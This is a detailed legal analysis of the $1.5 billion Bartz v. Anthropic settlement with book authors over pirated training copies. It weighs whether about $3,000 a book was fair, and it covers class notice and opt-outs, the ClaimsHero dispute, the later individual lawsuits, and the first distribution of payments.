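The objectors had a serious argument that $3,000 a book was too little. Anthropic took the books from sites it knew to be pirate libraries, partly to avoid the trouble of getting them lawfully. The settlement pays about 2 percent of the $150,000 maximum that Congress set for willful infringement, and about a tenth of the maximum for ordinary infringement. Anthropic could also afford more, since its May 2026 funding round raised over 40 times the settlement amount.

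At the May hearing, Robert Jacobson compared the payment with the maximum, according to Authors Alliance. He added that nobody could work out a proportionate payment without knowing how Anthropic had used each book.

The deterrence argument is that a company may find it cheaper to copy first and pay later. Anthropic downloaded about seven million files, many of them duplicates, so $1.5 billion comes to about $214 a file.

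Whether that is cheap depends on what Anthropic should have done instead. Under Alsup's fair use ruling, it could have bought and scanned a used copy of each book, usually for far less than $214. Authors who think training requires a license might reasonably find the payment low compared with a license fee. But the settlement did not give Anthropic a license for future use, so the two amounts would pay for different things.

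### The case for accepting it

Martínez-Olguín and Alsup both stressed that $3,000 is four times the $750 minimum. In his October 2025 opinion, Alsup added that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases, citing a study by Brady, Germano and Sprigman of cases that plaintiffs had won. But the most common award can be well below the average, and a typical copyright defendant has copied on a far smaller scale.

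Class counsel also repeated Alsup's remark that damages might be as low as "$1 or $5 or $10" a book. The argument is poor when applied to listed books, because their owners could choose statutory damages of at least $200.

A better argument for the settlement is that a judge does not have to find it the best possible. The Ninth Circuit has held that a settlement can be fair even if it pays only a fraction of what the class might have won. Class counsel cited *Cottle v. Plaid*, a 2021 case in which a judge in the same district accepted payments of $10 to $39, less than 1 percent of the $5,000 per violation that the statute allowed.

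### The odds that would justify a trial

One way to test the settlement is to ask how likely a given award had to be for a trial to be worth the same $1.5 billion:

Break-even chance = $1.5 billion ÷ (award per book × 482,460)

| Award per book | Total | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $362 million | None, since the settlement pays four times as much |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | About 10 percent |
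| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | About 2 percent |

These percentages are the chance of winning that particular amount for every book, keeping it through the appeals and collecting it, not the chance of winning the lawsuit. They can therefore be very low even for a case that Alsup called "strong".

The model also allows only two outcomes for each award, that amount or nothing, though a jury could have chosen any figure in the range. It leaves out the time an appeal takes and the extra cost of a trial. It also assumes that class members care only about the average result. Many people prefer a certain payment to a gamble, though most authors could probably bear losing $3,000 more easily than an injured person could bear losing money for medical care.

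A more useful calculation accounts for the chance that the class would eventually have collected something. The next table shows how large the average award would have had to be, at different chances of collecting, to match the settlement. The calculation uses an assumed three-year delay in payment and a discount rate of 5 percent a year. The percentages in the first column are illustrations, not estimates.

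| Chance of collecting an award | Average award needed per book | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | $4,800 | $2.3 billion |
| 50 percent | $7,200 | $3.5 billion |
| 25 percent | $14,400 | $6.9 billion |
| 10 percent | $36,000 | $17.4 billion |

In the first three rows, the required award is below the $30,000 maximum for ordinary infringement, so the class could have done better than the settlement without proving that Anthropic acted willfully. A jury that disliked what Anthropic did could easily have awarded $7,200 a book, but one that saw little harm in the copying could have awarded $750, leaving the class much worse off.

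Martínez-Olguín wrote that the objections were not based on "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards of a trial". That is a fair criticism of objectors who only compared $3,000 with $150,000. But she did not estimate the chance of winning or a likely award herself, and without those estimates she would have found a more careful objection harder to dismiss.

### The risks of continuing

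#### The challenge to the class

When the parties settled, the Ninth Circuit had not decided whether to review the class certification. Three days later, Alsup was due to hear Anthropic's request for an early appeal of the fair use ruling.

If the Ninth Circuit had broken up the class, the owners would have had to sue separately. A publisher with thousands of titles might have accepted that, but a separate suit would rarely have been worthwhile for an author with one book.

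Alsup, who was judging his own ruling, saw "almost no risk" that the main issues would undo certification, though he thought disputes over ownership might. Martínez-Olguín counted the petition as a reason to settle but did not say how likely it was to succeed. Appeals courts turn down most such petitions, so the risk was probably modest, but losing would have been very costly for most of the class.

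#### Fair use on appeal

This was probably the largest risk. An appeals court would have reviewed Alsup's weighing of the fair use factors without deferring to him, and the Supreme Court could then have taken the case. If either court had decided that the downloads were fair use, the class would have received nothing.

The law was still unsettled in December 2026. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026) counts 139 American copyright suits against AI companies by the end of August. The main developments since the *Bartz* settlement point in different directions:

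- ***Thomson Reuters v. Ross*.** On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence. Ross had trained a legal research tool on 2,243 summaries from Westlaw, the service it wanted to compete with. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, describes the ruling as the first by a U.S. appeals court on AI training.
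- ***Kadrey v. Meta*.** In a July 2026 summary, the law professor Contreras (2026) noted that nobody had yet appealed Meta's win on fair use and that a trial on other issues was still to come. One open issue is whether Meta illegally shared books with other users while downloading them, according to JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library*.
- **The OpenAI cases.** Copyright Alliance (2026) told a New York federal court in October that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. The final briefs were due on November 6, and the judge had set no hearing date when he approved that schedule, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).
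- **Music publishers' suits against Anthropic.** In October, a California federal judge seemed open to the company's argument that training Claude on lyrics was fair use, as Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported. At a later hearing she called its fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

The Third Circuit's decision is the best news for authors. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues on behalf of copyright owners that the decision's reasoning threatens other AI companies. But the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported. Third Circuit decisions also do not bind the Ninth Circuit. The facts differ too, because Ross, the defendant, had built a competitor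 to the source it copied, whereas the *Bartz* claim was about keeping a library of pirated books.

The later rulings make it less likely that appeals courts will accept every use of copyrighted material in AI training, which would have slightly improved the class's bargaining position. They do not show how the Ninth Circuit would have decided or that the class settled too early.

Unsettled law also affects damages. Anthropic could have argued that it honestly believed the downloads were fair use, and the *Kadrey* ruling would have made that belief look more reasonable. The evidence that the company knew the sites were illegal would have helped the authors, but knowing that a site is illegal is not quite the same as knowing that using it infringes copyright.

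#### Limits on very large awards

Constitutional due process limits how far damages can exceed the wrong they punish. Martínez-Olguín quoted a ruling in a privacy case against Facebook, in which the judge warned that "a multi-billion dollar verdict could create its own major risk for the class". Alsup had also noted that a judge could reduce an award that far exceeded the evidence.

Statutory damages raise this problem because they are set per work or per violation and require no proof of harm. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a 2022 case about automated marketing calls, the minimum of $500 a call produced an award of $925 million. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether the total was unconstitutional.

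This is a strong reason to discount the $72.4 billion figure but a weaker reason to accept $1.5 billion, because an award far below the maximum would still have been better for the class. Anthropic could also have challenged an award of $3.5 billion, but it would have found it harder to call that sum wildly disproportionate to the deliberate copying of 482,460 books.

#### Delay

Appeals could have lasted for years after a trial. Ross shut down its research platform, citing the cost of Thomson Reuters's lawsuit, five years before Thomson Reuters won on appeal. Authors who sued OpenAI in 2023 still had no ruling on fair use when the final briefs in their case were due.

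Delay alone does not justify giving up very much, however. At 5 percent a year, a three-year wait lowers the value of an award by about 14 percent. Even with the settlement, class members waited 15 months after the term sheet for their first payments. The more serious problem with waiting was the chance that something else would go wrong.

#### Ability to pay

Martínez-Olguín mentioned a possible change in a defendant's finances as one reason to avoid years of litigation.

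Anthropic's finances later improved. After the 2026 funding round and the stock market listing, it could have paid an award of a few billion dollars, though an award of $72.4 billion would still have exceeded the $65 billion it had raised in May. This argument for settling is therefore weaker in hindsight, except against the largest awards. But the lawyers negotiating in August 2025 could not have counted on the funding round or the listing.

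### Comparison with other settlements

*Bartz* was the first major American case over AI training to settle, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Considers Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Authors' Lawsuit* (2026), so the judge had no close precedent for the price. Later deals are only a limited guide. PYMNTS reported, for example, that Warner Music settled with the AI music companies Suno and Udio and planned joint products with them. A large music company can agree to such a partnership much more easily than the owners of half a million books can.

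Alsup instead compared the payment with a proposed class settlement over Google Books. Authors and publishers had sued Google for scanning millions of library books without permission. The settlement would have paid at most about $300 a book, a tenth of the *Bartz* figure. Judge Denny Chin rejected it in 2011, mainly because it would also have let Google sell access to whole books in the future unless the copyright owners objected.

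The comparison favors *Bartz* on price, but Google's conduct was also easier to defend. Google scanned books that libraries had lawfully acquired, rather than taking them from pirate sites, and showed users only short extracts from most of those still in copyright. The Google deal would also have given owners a share of future revenue on top of the $300.

The Google Books lawsuit shows the risk of continuing to litigate. The authors pressed on with their case, and in 2015 an appeals court held that Google's scanning and search service were fair use. Class members who might have received a small payment in 2011 got nothing. The *Bartz* plaintiffs had a better case, but they too would have needed an appeals court to reject fair use.

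### Requests for more than money

Some objectors wanted Anthropic to change how it used books, or to keep paying as long as it profited from the books. The table lists the main obstacle to each request.

| Request | Objector | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A licensing system | Burke-Garcia, Story | It concerned future use, which the release does not cover |
| Credit for authors in Claude's answers | Stewart | The lawsuit was not about Claude's outputs |
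| Deletion of AI models | Hale | Anthropic stated that it had not trained any commercial model on the two datasets |
| An end to training on scanned books | DesJardins | Alsup had ruled that the scanning and training were fair use |
| Destruction of every book the models use | Sills | The class claim covered only LibGen and PiLiMi |
| A share of continuing profits | Hootman | Statutory damages replace a claim to the infringer's profits |

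Martínez-Olguín could not rewrite the agreement. She could only have refused to approve it and hoped that the parties would add these terms, and the class had little leverage to demand most of them. Even when plaintiffs win at trial, a court can generally order the infringer only to stop the infringement they proved and to give up the infringing copies, and Anthropic had already agreed to destroy its copies.

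Hootman's question about continuing profits is harder to answer than the table suggests. If the pirated books helped build a product that Anthropic still sells, a single payment might seem too small. Liz Hyder argued that they had, claiming that one of the company's models "outputs entire books". Class counsel replied that she had not identified any pirated book that a model had reproduced, and that Anthropic could lawfully have used a scanned copy. Hyder's evidence does not show which copy a model learned from, but if Claude reproduces a book, the copyright owner can still sue over that output.

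A licensing system would also have required class members to give something up, because Anthropic would hardly have paid for future use without getting permission for it. Owners who did not want to license their work might then have had to opt out, and that requirement was the main problem with the Google deal. By settling only past claims, the *Bartz* lawyers left each owner free to refuse a license or negotiate one.

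### What the claims rate shows

By the final count, owners had claimed 93 percent of the listed books. Story had argued, wrongly, that the early numbers did "not bode well for full participation". Martínez-Olguín cited a case against New York City in which another judge called a claims rate of 86 percent "magnitudes above the average".

But the *Bartz* claims rate is the share of books claimed, whereas most class actions report the share of class members who filed. Class counsel compared their March figure of 54 percent of the books with a case in which 9.26 percent of 9,374 class members had filed claims. At that time, *Bartz* had 99,450 claims and 594,945 potential class members, or about 17 claims for every 100 people and organizations on the administrator's list. That is still a high rate, especially since some of those on the list may not have owned any rights, but it is much lower than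 54 percent.

The claims rate is also weak evidence that people thought $3,000 was enough. Filing a claim required only a form and some information about the book, and people didn't keep any rights by not filing. A high rate mainly shows that the notice reached people and that they thought the payment was worth the paperwork.

Opting out was a clearer sign of dissatisfaction, but the 350 valid, timely opt-outs covered less than 0.4 percent of the listed books. In *Churchill Village*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a settlement with 500 opt-outs from a class of 90,000, a higher rate than in *Bartz* on any plausible count of the class. Still, an author who opted out had to sue Anthropic to get anything, so probably many more authors were unhappy than opted out.

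The large publishers' decision to stay in the settlement is more informative. A publisher with 10,000 listed titles stood to share about $31 million with its authors before deductions, and the maximum statutory damages for those titles were $1.5 billion. It could afford its own lawyers and had enough at stake to sue without a class action. Publishers may have had other reasons to settle, such as hoping to sell licenses to AI companies. But if they had expected a trial to bring several times as much, more of them would probably have opted out.

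## Notice and the right to leave the settlement

Authors and publishers who thought they could get more than about $3,000 a book were free to opt out and sue Anthropic themselves. That right was useful only to people who heard about the settlement in time and understood what they would give up by staying in it.

### Why silence can bind someone

People normally lose a legal claim only if they agree to give it up or have had a chance to argue it in court. A class member who ignored the *Bartz* settlement did neither, but the law treats that silence as consent, on the theory that the person received fair warning and could easily have left. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a court cannot bind absent class members with claims for money unless they receive notice and a chance to opt out.

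However, a class member's silence is weak evidence of consent. In a court filing, ClaimsHero (2025), a law firm that recruited opt-outs, cited a Federal Trade Commission estimate that about 4 percent of people who receive direct notice of a class settlement file a claim. Most of the others probably never made a real decision. Courts therefore ask whether the notice was the best practicable, not whether everyone read it.

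If one owner of a book opted out in *Bartz*, the book left the settlement for all of its owners. An early version of the class notice, *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC Notice*, labeled this option "Exclude Yourself and all Rightsholders". The rule prevented Anthropic from paying one owner through the settlement while another sued over the same book, but it also let an author or publisher cancel the other's payment.

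### The notice campaign

JND, the settlement administrator, collected contact details from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial sources such as Amazon. The final approval order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the results:

| | People and organizations | Listed books they were linked to |
|---|---|---|
| JND sent a notice | 594,945 | 482,374 (99.98 percent) |
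| The notice did not come back as undeliverable | 506,194 | 480,114 (99.5 percent) |

JND also advertised in newspapers, magazines and trade newsletters, and its online ads appeared about 100 million times.

Judge Martínez-Olguín compared these results with guidance from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, which considers it reasonable to reach 70 to 95 percent of a class. The relevant figure, the 85 percent of people whose notices did not come back, is well within that range. The 99.5 percent figure is less informative because a book counts as reached if at least one of its owners was, so an author could have heard nothing even though the publisher received the notice.

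### Alsup's changes to the notice

The content of the notice caused more trouble than its reach. Before direct notices went out, Alsup (2025) found in *Third Order on Status Report re Class Notice* that class counsel had "steered" the whole process toward filing claims and away from opting out.

The settlement website had a prominent button for filing a claim but none for opting out. Class counsel had promised an electronic opt-out form, but there wasn't one. The claim form did not mention the right to leave, and Alsup thought that people who completed it would probably never realize they could opt out. The draft email included a number for filing a claim above the greeting.

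On November 20, 2025, he ordered class counsel to disable the claim form immediately and gave them until the morning of November 25 to fix the website. He set these requirements, among others:

- The choices to file a claim and to opt out had to be "equal in dignity". A button or prefilled form for one required an equivalent for the other.
- Class members had to see all four options (claim, opt out, object or do nothing) and their consequences before any button.
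- The email could no longer open by saying that the recipient might be entitled to money, and a section headed "How do I benefit?" had to go.
- Class counsel could send no other direct notices, and their social media ads could link only to the redesigned homepage.

Martínez-Olguín later overruled objections that the notice steered people toward claims, reasoning that the court had reviewed the notice in detail several times and given precise instructions. This is a good answer for the text that Alsup approved line by line. It is weaker for the website, because her order cites his instructions but no later finding that class counsel had followed them.

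### ClaimsHero's campaign for opt-outs

ClaimsHero, an Arizona firm, launched a web page and social media ads on October 27, 2025, to recruit authors who would opt out of the settlement and sue for up to $150,000 a book. Class counsel complained to the firm on November 2 and asked Alsup on November 4 to restrict its advertising.

The Bartz book authors accused ClaimsHero of a "bait-and-switch", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz book authors seek order from Judge Alsup v. allegedly misleading overture* (2025). They argued that the firm's name and its talk of claims made people think they were applying for the settlement money. In a warning to writers, the Authors Guild pointed out that the button that started the opt-out process read "Start Claim".

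#### The firm's defense

ClaimsHero denied that it had misled anyone. The original page mentioned opting out five times. People had to confirm twice that they wanted to leave the class, and the first sentence of the contract they signed also said so. Only six class members had signed up before the firm changed the page, and all six swore that they had understood what they were doing.

The firm also said it had changed the button to "Opt Out Today" on the day class counsel explained their concerns. Class counsel wanted the whole page deleted. ClaimsHero argued that deleting it would violate the First Amendment, which protects truthful advertising by lawyers. It cited *Gulf Oil v. Bernard*, a 1981 Supreme Court decision that requires a judge to make specific findings before limiting communication with a class, and to restrict as little speech as possible.

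It added that class counsel had their own reason to discourage opt-outs, since they could have received up to $375 million if the settlement survived.

ClaimsHero hurt its case by admitting that it had reused a graphic from its business helping people file claims in other class settlements. The graphic included the words "claim your share in minutes". The firm said this was an accident and removed the graphic, but an author who saw it could easily have misunderstood the offer.

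#### Alsup's orders

Alsup sided with class counsel at a hearing on November 13. He called the campaign a "blatant attempt" to trick people into opting out, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup blasts ClaimsHero attempt to trick class authors* (2025). He gave the firm 48 hours to:

- admit that it had never litigated in court, and that a second firm charging a higher contingency fee would handle the lawsuits
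- tell authors that he had found Anthropic's training of its models to be fair use
- drop the wording about "claims" that class counsel had objected to
- remove Anthropic's logos from its marketing.

ClaimsHero took down its Anthropic page, Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in *ClaimsHero removes pitch for opt outs from Anthropic Class Action settlement* (2025).

Alsup's second hearing, on November 25, lasted nearly four hours. He ordered ClaimsHero to warn prospective clients that they could get nothing if they opted out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Slams 'Hold-Up Artist' in $1.5 Billion Anthropic Pact* (2025). He also suspected that the firm wanted to collect opt-outs to get a quick payment from Anthropic. *Anthropic Judge Warns Firm Against 'Extortion' In Opt-Out Bid* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that he called this strategy "extortion".

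The six clients attended that hearing and told him that nobody had tricked them. Their evidence is credible, but they had confirmed their choice twice and signed a contract, which made them the least likely to be confused, so little can be inferred from it about authors who saw only an ad.

Alsup's concern about extortion makes more sense as a warning against recruiting authors with a promise to sue that the firm did not intend to keep. It seems overstated if it covers any negotiation after an opt-out, since most lawsuits settle and those who opt out are entitled to settle too. He took a similar position in December, when a Canadian publisher's lawyer asked Anthropic for better terms. He wrote that the publisher could opt out but could not "seek a sweeter deal than other class members" (Eslinger, 2025, *Anthropic Judge Rebuffs Bid For 'Sweeter' Part Of $1.5B Deal*).

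His orders were more measured than his language. They mostly required ClaimsHero to add information or correct its wording, which is close to the remedy the firm said the Constitution allowed. Class members also benefit from hearing from lawyers who are not paid out of the settlement, if those lawyers are honest about the risks.

### The missing fair use order

James Bartolomei, the lawyer who asked for more time at the May 2026 hearing, represented the authors Brenda Hampton and Chinonto Chakanga, among others. According to Authors Alliance, he argued that the settlement website had never given the class Alsup's fair use order or the briefs that led to it. Without them, he said, class members could not judge how much Anthropic might owe or whether to accept $3,000.

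He also objected in writing to the wording of the notice, calling it a "false binary" between taking the payment and getting nothing, according to TheDam.fm's *Authors File Objections to Anthropic Book Settlement Citing Misleading Notice*, a reposted press release. The objectors wanted the notice to stress that anyone who opted out could sue for up to $150,000 a book.

Courthouse News quoted Bartolomei as saying that nothing in his request for 35 more days "takes a dollar away from any class member who filed a claim". Anthropic would indeed have paid the same amount into the fund. But reopening the deadline could have delayed payments, and enough new opt-outs would have let Anthropic cancel the deal if it still had the right to do so.

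Martínez-Olguín rejected his clients' objections in July. She accepted that the fair use order had not been on the settlement website and that some filings had stayed sealed until January 21, 2026. But the court's website had the fair use, class certification and preliminary approval orders, and she thought these gave class members enough facts to decide. The notice also stated that statutory damages could range from $200 to $150,000 a book.

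Her conclusion is reasonable, since few authors would have made a different choice after reading a long legal opinion. But class counsel could easily have posted the order on the settlement website, which a novelist is much more likely to visit than a federal court's website. Alsup had also required ClaimsHero to tell its prospective clients about the part of the ruling that favored Anthropic, which suggests he thought the ruling mattered to the decision to opt out.

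### The deadline and the 350 opt-outs

The deadline for opting out moved twice:

- Alsup (2025), in *Order on Joint Motion to Extend the Notice Deadline*, gave class counsel until December 1, 2025, to send direct notice.
- The opt-out deadline was then January 15, 2026. The court extended it to January 29, according to the parties' *Case Management Statement* (2026).
- After class counsel asked for more time because of Alsup's memorandum on fees, the court extended it again, to February 9.
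- People who had opted out could change their minds until March 9, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic PBC*.

Hampton and Chakanga also objected that the notice period was too short. Class counsel put it at 56 days in their March draft ruling, the *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), counting the original 45 days and an 11-day extension. This seems to leave out the earlier two-week extension, since December 1 to February 9 is 70 days. Either figure is well above the 35 days in the district's guidelines.

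The 350 valid, timely opt-outs amount to about one for every 1,700 people and organizations that JND tried to notify. They covered 1,802 books, or about five per opt-out. At roughly $3,063 a book, the owners gave up about $5.5 million in payments. The maximum statutory damages for the same books would be $270 million.

### Late requests to leave

A judge can let someone opt out late if they missed the deadline through "excusable neglect", meaning for a reason the court considers forgivable. Judges generally look at why the person was late, how quickly they acted once they knew, and whether an exception would harm the other side or unsettle the result.

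In March, class counsel wrote in a draft ruling that nobody had yet shown excusable neglect. The Authors Guild reported that by the May hearing, they had agreed to accept late opt-outs from people who offered such an excuse. At the hearing, they dropped their opposition to the rest, but Anthropic objected.

Martínez-Olguín's July ruling mostly favored Anthropic. She refused eight of the ten late requests to leave the settlement described in the order and allowed two, from the novelist Laura Esquivel and her nephew and co-author, Castells. Their requests contrast most clearly with that of Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer, which she refused.

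| | Castells | Esquivel | Passman |
|---|---|---|---|
| First knew of the settlement | From Esquivel, by February 12 | February 10, from a friend | By April 17, when he asked his publisher about it |
| Asked to opt out | February 16 | March 30 | June 30 |
| Days after the deadline | 7 | 49 | 141 |
| Reason for the delay | He never received a notice | She had a stroke, and could not understand the English notice | None that the judge accepted |
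| Decision | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

Esquivel lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish. According to a filing quoted by Authors Alliance, the notice reached her around March 3, more than three weeks after the deadline. She also said nobody had provided a Spanish translation. The early version of the notice included a line in Spanish with a phone number and web address for a translated copy, but she could not have used it before the notice reached her. She had contacted a lawyer within two days of hearing about the case, and her stroke explains most of the later delay.

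Passman was in a much weaker position. JND had mailed him the full notice on December 1, a reminder on March 9 and another notice on April 29. None was returned. The last one was stamped as received on May 13, but he waited another seven weeks to file his request. Martínez-Olguín also thought that allowing an opt-out so long after the deadline would undermine the settlement's finality.

Only the December mailing could have helped Passman meet the deadline, and he may not have seen it, even though it was not returned. His delay after April is therefore the better reason for refusing him. Even if he first learned of the settlement that month, he waited more than ten weeks to act.

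### Lawsuits by people who left

About a third of the writers who opted out had joined a lawsuit by July 2026, according to Writer Beware. The table also draws on a report by Brittain and a court filing by Anthropic (2026).

| Plaintiffs | Filed | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| The journalist John Carreyrou and five other authors | December 2025 | Anthropic and, eventually, seven other technology companies |
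| Another opt-out, probably the publisher Chicken Soup for the Soul | March 17, 2026 | Anthropic and seven other companies |
| Dave Eggers, Vendela Vida and other writers, more than 25 in all | May 13, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Daniel Benjamin Gilbert | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| 100 authors, estates and publishers, in *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* | June 17, 2026 | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Ben Mann |

#### The Carreyrou suit

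Carreyrou and his co-plaintiffs are the six ClaimsHero clients who appeared before Alsup. Their lawyers include Freedman Normand Friedland, which had defended ClaimsHero at the November hearings. Alsup had warned the firm that promising to sue for authors and then backing out would be "so unethical you should be disbarred", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit with Copyright Suit from Writers*. The firm sued the following month.

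The six chose to file individual claims together instead of a class action. In their complaint, they argue that class settlements let AI companies dispose of valuable claims at "bargain-basement rates". But in June 2026, a federal judge ruled that they had to pursue the companies in separate lawsuits (Berg, 2026, *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*). Their case against Anthropic has since been consolidated with several other infringement suits against the company.

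That ruling makes the damages ClaimsHero now advertises harder to win. In July, its website advertised up to $750,000 per book, which would require the maximum award from each of five defendants. Authors may now have to win five separate cases to get it. The firm has also claimed more than 1,000 sign-ups. These could include people who stayed in the *Bartz* settlement, since they can still sue other companies.

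#### The later suits

Eggers, Vida and the other writers sued the day before the approval hearing. *After Opting Out Of Bartz, Authors File New Suit Against Anthropic* (Mealey's, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case. The claims include direct infringement, contributing to infringement by others, and removing copyright information from the books.

Gilbert's suit is partly about his publisher, Wiley. His contract gives him the whole recovery if he asks Wiley to pursue an infringer and it does not. He says that he asked and that Wiley did not answer within the 30 days he gave it. Wiley later told him it had filed a settlement claim, but that his opt-out had made it moot. He wants to establish that Wiley has no right to any of what he wins. If he succeeds, authors with similar contracts could keep much more by suing than by splitting a settlement payment.

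*Shakespeare* is the largest of the suits, and each plaintiff wants a separate jury trial. The plaintiffs are suing over uploading pirated books as well as downloading them, and seek damages of up to $25,000 per violation under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Some had missed the opt-out deadline and were waiting for permission to leave the class. Under the release, anyone whose request Martínez-Olguín refused cannot sue Anthropic over past copying of a listed book.

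Unlike class members, the opt-outs have a chance at a larger award and kept their claims over AI training, which another judge could decide differently from Alsup. But they also risk a court finding that the downloads themselves were fair use. All five suits appear to be pending in December 2026, since no judgment or settlement has been reported in any of them.

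## From judgment to payment

The July 20 judgment bound the class but did not release any money to it. Under the settlement agreement, payments to rightsholders had to wait for the effective date, which depended on who appealed and why.

### The effective date

The effective date comes one business day after the time to appeal runs out or, if anyone appeals, after the appeals end. Class counsel's *Status Report* of September 2, 2026 quotes an exception for appeals "solely with respect to the Fee Award and/or service awards".

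The exception makes sense because an appeal over fees can only change how much of the fund the lawyers receive. If an appeals court rejected the settlement itself after payments went out, the administrator would have to try to recover about $1 billion from a very large number of authors and publishers. If fee appeals also blocked payments, any lawyer unhappy with a fee could hold up the whole class's money and ask for something in return for dropping the appeal.

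In August, class counsel warned that an appeal could delay payments, according to the Textbook & Academic Authors Association (TAA, 2026). But the only two appeals filed by the August 19 deadline came from law firms that had received no fee. Class counsel and Anthropic agreed that both appeals concerned only the fee award, so the settlement took effect the next day.

Stacy Werner, who had objected to the settlement, mailed an "Objector's Request to Appeal/Intervene in Appeal" postmarked August 25, six days after the deadline to appeal. Class counsel told Martínez-Olguín that this was not a notice of appeal, that a proper notice would now be too late, and that she could deny the request without further briefing. Federal rules let a judge extend the deadline for someone who has a good enough excuse and asks within 30 days of missing it. No ruling on Werner's request has been reported, but payments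 went ahead in November.

The six days mattered more than the strength of her arguments, because even a weak appeal against the approval, if filed on time, would have postponed the effective date until the Ninth Circuit resolved it.

### The first distribution

By mid-November, class counsel expected the escrow account to hold about $1.083 billion, made up of Anthropic's first three payments and interest. The *Status Report* sets out what they planned to subtract:

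| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected balance | $1,083,000,000.00 |
| 70 percent of the lawyers' fee | −$71,092,777.70 |
| Past litigation expenses | −$2,635,197.46 |
| Service awards | −$45,000.00 |
| Cost reserve | −$18,220,000.00 |
| Left for class members | $991,007,024.84 |

Dividing the last figure by the 449,731 claimed books gives $2,203.56 per book.

The lawyers take 70 percent of their fee because Anthropic had paid 70 percent of the settlement, $1.05 billion of the $1.5 billion. About $7.1 million of the $71.1 million stays in the account under the judge's 10 percent holdback, so the lawyers receive about $64 million from this distribution.

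Only the remaining 30 percent of the fee should reduce the second distribution. That would leave about $419.5 million of Anthropic's last $450 million, or $933 per book. The two payments together come to about $3,136, some $73 more than the award would be without the interest already in the account. Interest on the last deposit should add perhaps $40 more per book if the rate averages 3.5 percent a year.

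What an author actually receives depends mostly on the split with the publisher:

| Author's share | First payment | Second payment, before interest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $2,204 | $933 |
| 50 percent | $1,102 | $466 |
| 10 percent | $220 | $93 |

The 50 percent row shows the default for trade and university press books. The 10 percent row shows what some textbook authors would get if their publishers' claims succeeded.

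### From September notices to November payments

The agreement called for payments within 28 days of the effective date, or about September 17, but allowed class counsel to choose a later date. They used the extra time to show claimants how the administrator proposed to divide each book's payment. They also expected the account to earn the class about $8 million more by mid-November, or $18 per book.

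The main steps were these:

- **By September 4.** JND, the settlement administrator, sent claimants a notice with a link to an online portal. There they could see who else had claimed each book and what percentage each claimant wanted.
- **September 15.** Martínez-Olguín approved an update to the settlement website that promised the first payments by November 15, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026).
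- **September 17.** The period for resolving disagreements grew from 30 to 60 days, according to the Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026).
- **October 23.** Class counsel and Anthropic told the judge that they now expected to pay in the week of November 23, PayAuthors reported.
- **November 13.** JND told claimants which of their books it was about to pay for.
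- **November 20.** This was the last day to dispute a payment. A dispute removed the book from the first distribution but not from later ones.

The longer dispute period probably explains the delay of about a week. Sixty days from September 4 was November 3, which left too little time to send new notices, let people respond and pay them by November 15.

Claimants also had to give a tax number before JND would pay them. For authors outside the United States, this meant uploading a separate tax form.

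### Why claimants disagreed

The September notices revealed many conflicting claims. *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) covered these problems for the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch on the day JND was due to finish sending the notices.

Some conflicts arose because publishers mistakenly claimed 100 percent of a book when they meant to choose the even split. JND corrected those claims in mid-September. Writer Beware listed publishers that had reportedly made incorrect claims, including Scholastic, Kensington, Wizards of the Coast and several university presses. Some agents also claimed 15 percent. The Authors Guild pointed out that agents do not own rights in the books, so any commission has to come from the author.

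#### Books whose rights had reverted

Publishing contracts often let an author take back the rights to a book that has gone out of print. An author who had done so might claim the whole payment and then find that the old publisher wanted half.

The Authors Guild thinks an author should generally receive the full payment if the rights reverted before August 10, 2022, the later of the two download dates the Guild uses. If they reverted afterwards, the publisher may have a valid claim, because it owned the rights when Anthropic copied the book.

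That rule is sensible, but proving what happened can be hard. Some authors have no reversion letter, and others never asked for their rights back even though the publisher stopped selling the book years ago. The Guild asked publishers to withdraw their claims on books with no sales in more than ten years. According to Faisal, the Guild was still warning in late November that many publishers were contesting authors' shares for out-of-print books.

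#### Textbooks

Education works had no default split on the claim form and produced some of the widest disagreements. Authors reported that publishers were claiming 85 to 100 percent, according to TAA's *Next Steps in Bartz v Anthropic Settlement* (2026).

The publishers base their argument on the contract, in which a textbook author often signs over the whole copyright and keeps only a right to royalties. Few of these contracts cover money recovered from infringers, so many publishers apply the ordinary royalty rate. If the author earns 10 percent on sales, the publisher claims 90 percent of the settlement payment.

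The first step of this argument is stronger than the second. The publisher may well own the copyright outright, but a royalty rate reflects the publisher's costs of editing, printing and selling a book. A settlement payment involves almost none of those costs, so the parties might not have agreed to divide it the same way. A contract that clearly assigns this kind of income would be a better guide than either argument.

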